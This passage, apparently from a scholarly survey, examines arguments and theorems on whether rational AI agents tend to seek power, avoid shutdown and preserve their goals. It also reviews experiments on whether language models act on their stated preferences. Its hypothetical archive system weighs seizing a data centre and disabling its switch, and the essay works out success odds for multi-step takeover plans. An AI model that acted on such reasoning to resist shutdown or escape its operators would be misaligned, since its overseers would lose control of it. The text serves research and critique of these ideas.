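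Favouring further choices is also different from favouring survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death and the same choice again if it lives. Suppose there are at most ten rounds. Only one of the eleven possible plans starts with the safe option, so a resolute agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan has a 10/11 probability of pulling the trigger in the first round.

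Gallow therefore accepts goal preservation as a convergent means in many decisions, but finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The support is weak, even though a 91% bias is not weak in itself, because the link between having more choices and doing the things on Bostrom's list depends on the decision the agent faces.

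The even odds also depend on the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. The archive system from the first section values every world with a finished catalogue at 1 and every other world at 0, so if we know how it values one such world, we know how it values millions of others. The goals that writers on AI usually discuss have this structure, because they concern some feature, such as paperclips or digits of pi, that many worlds share. An act that makes the feature more likely is then good for the agent across all those worlds, and the odds are no longer even. Gallow could fairly answer that this structure is itself an assumption about the agent's goals, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to need no such assumption.

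### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring resources *promotes* almost any goal. On a natural account, which Bostrom's wording suggests he has in mind, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But this account needs a baseline for comparison, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to specify one.

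If the baseline is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then doing nothing cannot promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing. If the baseline is instead the chance of success when the agent does not perform the act in question, an act can guarantee success without counting as promoting the goal. Suppose an applicant is sure to get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he did not write to the head. Writing to the head then makes no difference to his chances, so it does not count as promoting his goal. A third proposal compares the chance just after the act with the chance just before it. Sharadin imagines an academic who will very probably publish regularly and therefore starts with a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing only occasionally would give a 75% chance. On this proposal,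 occasional publication works against tenure, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

As a remedy, Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Writing to the head promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the president, who would reject him, but not compared with writing to the dean. Instrumental reasons then become comparative too, which makes the convergence argument much less alarming. For example, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he has nothing else to eat.

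The same goes for acquiring extreme levels of resources. Acquiring them rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent will seldom face only those two options, and Sharadin remarks that we could prevent the situation by giving every agent a basic income. The comparison that ought to worry us is with acquiring a moderate amount, and he thinks it is false that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class is worse off with the million.

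These examples are less reassuring than they seem if the agent maximizes expected utility, because success is rarely certain and such an agent values even small gains in probability. If moderate resources give the archive system a 90% chance of finishing its catalogue, and control of a whole data centre would give it 99%, then it is better off with the data centre, however modest its goal. Sharadin's best answer, like Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire, is that pursuing resources can go badly wrong even if having them would help. Suppose that a failed attempt to seize the data centre would lead the operator to shut the system down, leaving a 10% chance that someone else finishes the catalogue. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth making only when 0.99*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.90, which requires *p* to be above about 90%. A perfectly rational system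 with an 80% chance of success would not make the attempt.

He applies the same distinction to *open-ended* goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, for which more resources always seem useful. Even if more resources are always useful, pursuing an extreme amount need not be a better bet than pursuing a moderate amount. If it were, Bostrom would still have to show that most superintelligent agents will have open-ended goals. The argument would then depend on a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, whereas its appeal was that it could leave those goals unspecified.

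Sharadin also considers the *fit-based* account of promotion, which uses no probabilities. On this account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count all the sand on the beach, each grain it counts promotes that goal. An agent can even promote an impossible goal, such as achieving nothing, whose probability is always zero. But if the sand-counter has counted the same number of grains either way, the world matches its goal no better when it owns a thousand power stations than when it owns none. So on the fit-based account, agents have no general reason to acquire resources.

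But this account seems to give no reason for ordinary preparation either. Buying flour does not make a world without a cake much more like a world with one, yet anyone who wants to bake a cake has a reason to buy flour. Sharadin reports that defenders of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, and he accepts that doing so brings back the problem of baselines. An agent that never took preparatory steps would hardly count as perfectly rational, so the comparative account is the more serious challenge. If it is right, the convergence argument needs information about what else the agent could do and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

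### Dropping the goal

Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more than anything else on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025), argues that instrumental rationality does not require it. The paper separates *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Proponents of the convergence thesis can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want the thesis to cover agents with any goals. An agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. While it has the goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires, and once it has dropped the goal, that requirement no longer applies. Southan and colleagues agree that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and that a rational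 agent may keep it for this reason, but they deny that dropping it is an instrumental mistake.

One of their examples concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a simplified version, the job takes two days, and Marian knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button, and spends the second day on something else. She never neglects the goal while she has it, because she works towards it on the first day and has lost it by the second.

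The obvious reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall, and she knew she would never finish it unless she pressed the button. Keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it, and she rejected that means. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that agents normally must not deprive themselves of means they will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. They say means-rationality does not forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes, because the agent never fails at a goal it has at the time.

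This answer makes irrationality depend on when the goal fails, whereas the necessary-means principle from the last section depends on what the agent intends now. Marian violates the principle for as long as she has the goal and does not intend to press the button, even if luck later gets the wall painted. The timing problem is more convincing when an agent drops a goal on the spot, because it then never has the goal while neglecting the means. For machines, the worrying case is usually more like Marian's. If an operator announces that retraining will replace the archive system's goal tomorrow, the system still has its goal today and has time to try to prevent the change.

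A further difficulty is that an expected utility maximizer may have no reason to preserve its goals. Suppose that two acts would each produce ten paperclips today, but one would also change the agent's goal from making paperclips to making cakes. An agent that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent between the acts. An agent that counts all future paperclips avoids the second act, because it would later make cakes instead of paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the general argument that an entity fixated on maximizing a utility function will never choose an act that it foresees would alter that function. The argument assumes that the agent judges the whole future by its present goals. If the agent instead judged each future moment by the goals it would have at that moment, it would have a motive to adopt goals that are trivially easy to satisfy.

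Southan and colleagues can accept that a machine that judges the future by its present goals would guard those goals. They dispute that rationality makes every agent do so, since judging the future this way requires more than having a goal and taking the means to it. They can disagree with Gallow about goal preservation, although both assume perfect rationality, because Gallow's agent ranks future worlds by its present desires, including worlds in which it no longer has those desires. It therefore has something to lose by changing them. For predictions about AI, the useful question is then which sort of agent training will produce. Southan and colleagues do not predict that machines will abandon their goals, and they allow that there may be other grounds for expecting machines to keep them.

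### How far an agent would go

Even an agent that keeps its goals and seeks resources may do little harm. Thorstad therefore distinguishes Goal Pursuit from *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue convergent means so far that their success would be a catastrophe for humanity. For example, he can pursue money by earning a salary, saving some of it and asking for a raise, while still refusing to rob a bank.

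A machine can be like this too. Suppose the archive system has a 90% chance of finishing as things stand, 95% with a second server, and 96% with control of the entire data centre. It also cares about its operator's wishes, so taking the server without asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.02, and seizing the data centre lowers it by 0.30. The three options are then worth 0.90, 0.93 and 0.66. The system takes only the server, which makes it about as dangerous as an employee who borrows a colleague's computer. An equally rational system with no concern for the operator would seize the data centre to gain one more percentage point, provided the seizure was safe and had no other drawbacks.

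The bank example works because people nearly always have many ends, and a robbery would harm most of them. Proponents of the convergence thesis can object that a machine may have no similar reasons to hold back. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a superintelligence with open-ended preferences that nothing could fully satisfy. It would rather have the whole universe than share it, and it would want to stop humans from building a rival, perhaps so urgently that it acted before it was ready. If a machine has such preferences and nothing to counter them, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is hard to reject. But this adds fairly detailed assumptions about the machine's goals to the premise of instrumental rationality. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in replies to critics of their work on whether humanity will survive AI, likewise treat the claim that AIs will form goals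 in conflict with ours as a separate challenge from instrumental convergence.

### The case for power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* tests the thesis as it applies to power and finds some truth in it. If one position gives an agent every option that another does, plus others, the agent can achieve its goals at least as well from the first position, whatever those goals are, as long as the extra options have no drawbacks. But real positions seldom compare so neatly. A newspaper owner and a general can each do things that the other can't, and which of them has more power depends on the purpose. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may be of limited use for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

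He makes an important exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The problem of ranking disappears for them, since an agent that could bring about any outcome at all would have the newspaper owner's options and the general's too. Gallow's arithmetic agrees with this more than his conclusion might suggest. Preserving one's desires came out likelier than not because it allowed the agent to take the best of several endings, and an agent with absolute power could take the best of them all. (Several mathematical results about power, including those of Turner and colleagues, belong to "How much rationality the power-seeking theorems need". Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, asks how much such results bear on existential risk.)

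Carlsmith considers systems that plan and understand the uses of power. He argues that when such a system misbehaves because it is planning toward an objective its designers did not intend, some of the misbehaviour will by default be power-seeking, because power is useful for so many objectives. This argument does not assume that goals are drawn at random, and it does not cover well-behaved systems or all possible minds. Designers can still make power-seeking less attractive, for example by giving a system short-term objectives, limiting what it can do, or changing its circumstances so that a bid for power is unlikely to succeed.

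Carlsmith's full argument has six steps, and he gave each a probability assuming that the earlier ones hold. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%), and there will be strong incentives to do so (80%). Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%), this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%), and that will be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If we treat the first two steps as certain, so that capable planners are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, the original figures give only about 10%. Most of his doubt was about what these planners would want and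 whether anyone could stop them.

### Whether the premise is enough

Even in its strongest form, then, the instrumental premise is not sufficient for the convergence thesis. A perfectly rational agent takes the means that its ends call for all things considered, so it seeks power when doing so is a good bet and not otherwise. To predict that it will seek power, we need to know that more power would serve some of its goals, that its other ends do not outweigh those goals, and that it is likely enough to succeed. The critics show that a proponent has to argue that advanced machines will meet these conditions, using facts about how people train machines and what those machines can do. None of the critics shows that the machines will fail to meet them.

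When the conditions are close to being met, perfect rationality makes an agent's good behaviour a poor guide to its future conduct. If nothing else changes, the archive system that needs a 90% chance of seizing the data centre will never try at 89% and will always try at 91%. Its operators could see only good behaviour for years while its abilities slowly grew. Bostrom warns that such an agent's behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better without us. A system that takes useful means only some of the time could also change course, but not every time the odds became good enough.

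## How much rationality the power-seeking theorems need

If a machine takes useful means only some of the time, whether it is dangerous depends on how much instrumental rationality the convergence argument requires. The first in a series of mathematical results on this question assumes an agent that never makes a mistake. A later one replaces that assumption with a condition so weak that an agent can meet it while doing as badly as possible by the standard of its own goals.

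### Optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the agent got there. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* assigns an action to each state. Rewards are discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. An *optimal* policy achieves the highest possible expected total of discounted reward. An agent that follows one satisfies the instrumental premise completely, since it always knows which state it is in and always takes the best action.

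Suppose switching off leads to one lasting outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Switching off is optimal in the two where its outcome gets the 10, and staying on is optimal in the other four. The counts are the same for any three different numbers.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say one act is optimal for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour that act as favour the alternative. This definition weights all rearrangements equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some than others.

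The general theorem compares the futures open to an agent after one act with those open to it after another. Suppose that some relabelling of states matches every future open to the agent after switching off with one open to it after staying on. Suppose also that the agent can reach each set of futures only through the corresponding act. Then any reward function that makes switching off better can be rearranged into one that makes staying on better, and staying on is optimal for most reward functions. Real environments seldom have such exact symmetries. But if the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, we need only compare the places where it could settle permanently. Shutdown is a single place with no way out, so if there are several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

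To connect this with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, V\*(*s*, γ) is the expected total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the state it is stuck in. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two such numbers.

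The definitions alone do not imply that optimal agents seek power in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three endings. A second path leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which the agent can reach two of those endings sooner. The second path is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best ending is usually one of those two and the first path would take longer to reach it.

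Turner and colleagues warn that real tasks are often partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They add that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their suggestion that such machines would accumulate resources to the detriment of others is a conjecture.

### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision rule with a parameter, such as a utility function, that can be changed without changing the rest of the rule. The rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some way of rearranging the parameter turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, each setting that favours the first set can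 be matched with *n* of its own that favour the second, so settings that favour the second set outnumber those that favour the first by at least *n* to one.

In the three-outcome example, *n* is 2, because one can swap the value of switching off with the value of either outcome that requires staying on. The table shows the probability that the agent stays on under several rules that meet the condition, using the values 10, 5 and 0.

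| Rule | Switching off is worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Choose with probability that rises exponentially with value (*Boltzmann rationality*) | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (*satisficing*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and take the better | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2/3 |
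| Choose an outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2/3 |

The theorem also covers *quantilizers*, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options, such as the best tenth. More generally, it covers any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, as long as the larger set of options contains relabelled copies of the smaller one.

The averages agree because these rules treat the outcomes alike except for their values. Each outcome therefore comes up equally often over all six rearrangements, and two of the three involve staying on. This is why the theorem needs so little rationality, but it also limits how far the theorem supports the convergence thesis. An agent that chooses the worst outcome does as badly as it can by its utility function (unless we say that its real ends are the opposite ones), and an agent that chooses at random ignores its utility function.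 Both tend to stay on because more of the outcomes involve staying on, not because staying on helps them achieve anything. The result still bears on Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents do, but the usefulness of staying on no longer explains why they do it.

The theorem excludes rules that no change of parameter can redirect, such as Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" rule, which makes the same choice whatever its parameter. In the three-outcome example, an agent with a fixed habit of switching off never stays on, however much it would gain by doing so.

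Lack of ability can have the same effect as a fixed habit. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get through a series of rooms. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so a reward in another room can't draw the player there. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable in general, because a good learning algorithm is one that people can direct to many tasks. In 2022 they thought that agents of the time were harmless in this respect only because they could not learn actions complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes.

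### Mistakes in choosing and mistakes in acting

Under every rule in the table, the agent chooses an outcome and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A driver who picks her destination at random has no sensible reason to go there, but she still has to take the right turns. The theorem therefore relaxes the requirement that an agent choose its outcome well, but its examples still assume that the agent can bring that outcome about.

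A rule retargetable only over its immediate moves can have the opposite tendency. The player in Montezuma's Revenge starts with five possible moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. A rule that assigns values to moves without regard to where they lead will choose one of the other four for most settings of those values, and the player will die.

If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, a perfect agent stays on with probability 2/3. If the agent makes its first move at random 20% of the time, it stays on with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.63. Occasional lapses barely change the prediction, because the agent has only one move to get wrong.

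Mistakes that the agent expects to make later can also weaken its reason to keep its options open. Suppose that it makes the first choice perfectly but knows that, if it stays on, it will pick the better of the two remaining outcomes only with probability *q*. Suppose also that the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The better of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so staying on is worth (1 + *q*)/3 on average. This is also the probability that staying on beats switching off. The agent therefore stays on with probability 2/3 when *q* is 1, but with probability only 1/2 when its second choice is a coin toss (*q* = 1/2), the same chance that Gallow found for one-off choices between two acts.

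Turner and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix to their paper. You could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore also define power relative to the policies that an agent can actually find. In their example, moving right can lead to three endings, but two of them require particular actions out of an astronomically large number. Moving left can lead to only two endings, both easy to find. A perfect agent has more power on the right, while an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the left. An agent's capability therefore partly determines which means are worth pursuing.

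### Long plans

An AI may need one step to refuse to switch off, but might need 20 to seize control of a data centre. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Increasing each step's reliability to 99% raises the 20-step plan's chance of success to about 82%, but raises the one-step plan's chance only from 95% to 99%.

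An agent that knows how reliable it is will take this into account before it starts. The archive system in the previous section had good reason to seize the data centre only if its chance of success was above about 90%. For a plan of 20 steps, that requires each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. At 99% per step, the system would leave the data centre alone, even though it has the goal and acts on it. An agent that overestimated its reliability might try anyway and probably fail, which would at least give its operators a warning.

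In these figures, a single failed step ruins the plan, but agents can often notice a mistake and try again. If the 95% agent notices every mistake and can repeat each step once, a step fails only 0.25% of the time, because both attempts have to fail. The whole plan then succeeds about 95% of the time. If the agent notices only half its mistakes, the plan still succeeds about 59% of the time, compared with 36% when it can't correct any.

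Error correction helps less when some steps allow only one attempt. If a failure at any of five steps would alert the operator, and the agent can repeat the other 15, the plan succeeds about 75% of the time even if the agent notices every mistake. Repetition is also useless against a lapse that recurs. A system with a fixed habit of stopping before it locks its operator out will stop there on the second attempt as well. And correcting an error is itself a way of taking the means to an end, so a system that sees that a step has failed but carries on regardless gains nothing from having seen it. ("Whether model agents act on what they know" covers measurements of such failures.)

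Lapses may also come in clusters. If a system works perfectly on 95% of days and badly on the rest, it will complete a 20-step plan that fits into one day about 95% of the time, even without error correction. A measured error rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict how a system will do on a long plan. How much rationality a convergence argument needs depends on the means it concerns. An imperfect agent can easily refuse to switch off, but a takeover with many steps that can't be retried requires very high reliability.

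### Agents with learned goals

The first two theorems count all rearrangements of a parameter, though designers do not choose among these at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the count to a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

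Suppose such an agent reaches a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or continue. Training has not fixed the rewards of these new states, so swapping them produces another goal in the compatible set. Take a goal under which shutting down is optimal, and swap the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent now does better by continuing, because it can collect the larger reward on every visit. If *n* such states are available, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is two-thirds for two states and 90% for nine.

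Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent learns a goal drawn at random from those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, the agent gives enough weight to the future, and it can't get back to any familiar state from the new situation. Rewards are also never negative. This last assumption matters because an agent that received negative reward in every active state could have good reason to shut down.

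The result also reintroduces optimality, because the proof assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally in the new situation, even if its designers did not intend that goal. The result is therefore about which goals an agent may acquire in training, and it does not show that an agent that pursues its goals only intermittently would behave the same way.

### Objections to the theorems

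Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about even a perfect agent's behaviour by counting rearrangements of its values. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the rearrangements of these numbers make one of the crimes the best option, but he is not therefore likely to commit one, because he acts on his actual values and could not easily have had the others. Similarly, if shutting down is the best option under a machine's actual values, the fact that staying on is best under most rearrangements matters only if training could easily have produced one of those instead.

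Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need to give an argument for this difficulty rather than assume it. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly provides one by showing how goals that fit the training equally well can lead to different behaviour afterwards. But it still relies on a random choice among those goals.

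Designers' intentions might also make shutdown avoidance more likely than the count of possible goals implies, because most useful tasks require the machine to be running. A goal chosen for its usefulness may therefore favour staying on more often than a goal chosen at random. Designers can counteract this by giving the machine the goal of obeying shutdown commands. Either way, the prediction depends much more on facts about design and training than on the number of possible goals.

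Thorstad also objects to how outcomes are counted. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The machine can move freely there and do something like count sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. For instance, if Dreamland contains 98 lasting outcomes, staying out offers only two, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best, a perfect agent stays out with probability 2%. Thorstad concludes that either Dreamland would easily solve the shutdown problem, or a sophisticated agent would regard its states as much the same and the count would not predict what the agent does.

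The second answer is more plausible. The archive system cares about catalogues, so every sheep-counting state in which the catalogue is unfinished has the same value to it. It would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because neither helps to finish the catalogue. This saves the prediction for that system by relying on what the system wants, as Thorstad says one must. Tarsney makes the related point that formal results give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis if they depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

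The theorems also reach a weaker conclusion than arguments about catastrophe need. Thorstad observes that an agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense when it is well placed to achieve its goals, and that an agent whose goal is to save the whales can seek such power without harming anyone. Avoiding shutdown would make a dangerous machine harder to stop, but a tendency to avoid shutdown does not show that machines will try to disempower humanity. Defenders of the theorems can accept this and still use the theorems to support the narrower claim about shutdown.

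Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume agents capable of overpowering humanity, yet describe them with simple models of reinforcement learning that lack moral understanding. He notes that language models can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would fail to see why disempowering people is wrong. Thorstad accepts that a machine might see this and still lack the motivation to act on it, but he wants an argument that it would. Doubts about the instrumental premise matter to both sides of this dispute, because a machine that often fails to act on what it believes its ends call for may neglect a useful means to power, but may equally neglect what its concern for people requires.

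Alexander Turner, who led the work on the first two papers, has become critical of some uses of the theorems. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a capable learning algorithm need not produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward. Reward changes the network during training, and the agent may generalize from that training in some other way. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about making AI safe, and regrets not accepting this criticism when he first heard it. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he also argues against prominent counting arguments for expecting AI systems to become deceptive. He still thinks we can learn something from the power-seeking theorems about agents that plan with internal goals.

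Before he changed his mind about optimal policies, Turner defended the theorems as a way of ruling behaviour out. You can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but you can be confident that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that staying on would serve a machine's goal much better than shutting down, a more intelligent machine should be able to see it too. This defence doesn't require the machine to be optimal, but it does require the machine to act on an advantage it can see. The archive system could see the advantage, since it explained why it should disable its switch, but it went on typing instead.

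## Whether models act on the outcomes they say they prefer

Language models usually answer when asked which of two states of the world they prefer, and their answers are fairly consistent with one another. Researchers have since tested whether models also act to bring about the states they prefer. Models give advice that matches their stated preferences and choose tasks that they rate highly, but there is little sign that they work harder to bring about an outcome they like.

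### How researchers fit utilities to choices

Most of these tests borrow a method from Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering*. A prompt describes two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and tells the model to reply only with A or B. The researchers put each question in both orders and repeat it, so for each pair they know how often the model chose each side. They then fit a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

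P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, this gives Φ(1), or about 84%. If the numbers that best fit some of a model's answers also predict the rest, its preferences are close to a single ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to the choices 23 models made among 500 outcomes, and the fit improved with scale. Larger models chose more decisively, and the chance that their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest. Larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utilities.

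One test examined whether models value starting states as means to final states. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states, and a fixed probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. For example, one starting state might lead to the good final state 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the good final state is worth 10 to a model and the bad one is worth 0, a model that values the starting states only as means should rate them at 7 and 2. The researchers searched for final-state values that would best explain a model's ratings of all four states, and measured the remaining error. The error was substantially smaller in larger models. It stayed high when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the ratings drew on the models' knowledge of which states lead to which.

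Mazeika and colleagues also posed open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers describe this as utility maximization, but the models only stated a choice and did not act on it. The result mainly shows that models give similar answers when the question takes a different form.

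Two other findings concern convergent means directly. Models of every size moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, while dislike of coercive power increased with scale. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This aversion resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but it is only a stated preference. Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

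### Ladders of outcomes

If a model's rankings were unreliable, it would have little to act on. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar raise this doubt in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven-rung ladders. In one ladder, the middle rung is a human being happy for ten minutes, the lowest is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

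When models compared rungs of the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models choose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. As the rungs get better, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative. On average, models met this standard on only 59.5% of the ladder-and-alternative combinations. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death, it twice became less likely to choose the happiness when its amount increased.

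This test is severe because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of the combinations would pass. The average score is therefore compatible with models that get most steps right. The other measures in *Incoherent Values?* support this reading. Curves that never fall fitted the choices closely, and in 77% of the combinations a statistical test found that choices tended to rise with the rungs. But the paper still counts the dips as incoherence, because the same models had ordered the rungs correctly when they compared them directly.

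They also doubt that coherence increases with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed on 25.3% of combinations, the mid-sized one on 54.1% and the full-sized one on 41.3%. Reasoning raised the smallest model's score to 58.2%, higher than the full-sized model's score without reasoning, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. By contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between questions to answer and found fewer cycles in the choices of the more capable models. The trend weakened somewhat when they excluded models that strongly tended to choose the option in a particular position.

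Because a small difference between outcomes in a model's ranking may mean little, an experiment on whether models act on their preferences can compare outcomes that are far apart in the ranking.

### Prizes for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman ran such an experiment on seven models from six developers, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving a certain number of people of some religion, people of some nationality, or animals of some species. The fourth consisted of political policies. Rankings fitted to some of each model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never less than 88.9%. The models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. In the animal rankings, every model put saving 60 humans at the top and saving a cockroach near the bottom.

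The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 pairs in all.

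If models worked for what they preferred, the entries written for preferred prizes should usually have won. They won 51.2% of untied comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The win rate ranged from 47.9% for translation to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and every task's interval included 50%.

Preferred prizes also did not reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but these individual tests could have missed a small effect. The judges called more than half of the pairs a tie, which left about 138 decided comparisons per combination. After the correction for running 28 tests at once, a preferred prize would have had to win about 63% of those comparisons to show a statistically significant effect. The pooled figure is more informative, and makes an average advantage of more than about four percentage points unlikely.

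Zhou and Ackerman also had to show that their tasks and judges could detect a difference in effort, so they ran several other comparisons with the same kinds of prompt.

| Comparison | Share won by the first side (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort against no such instruction | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
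| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |
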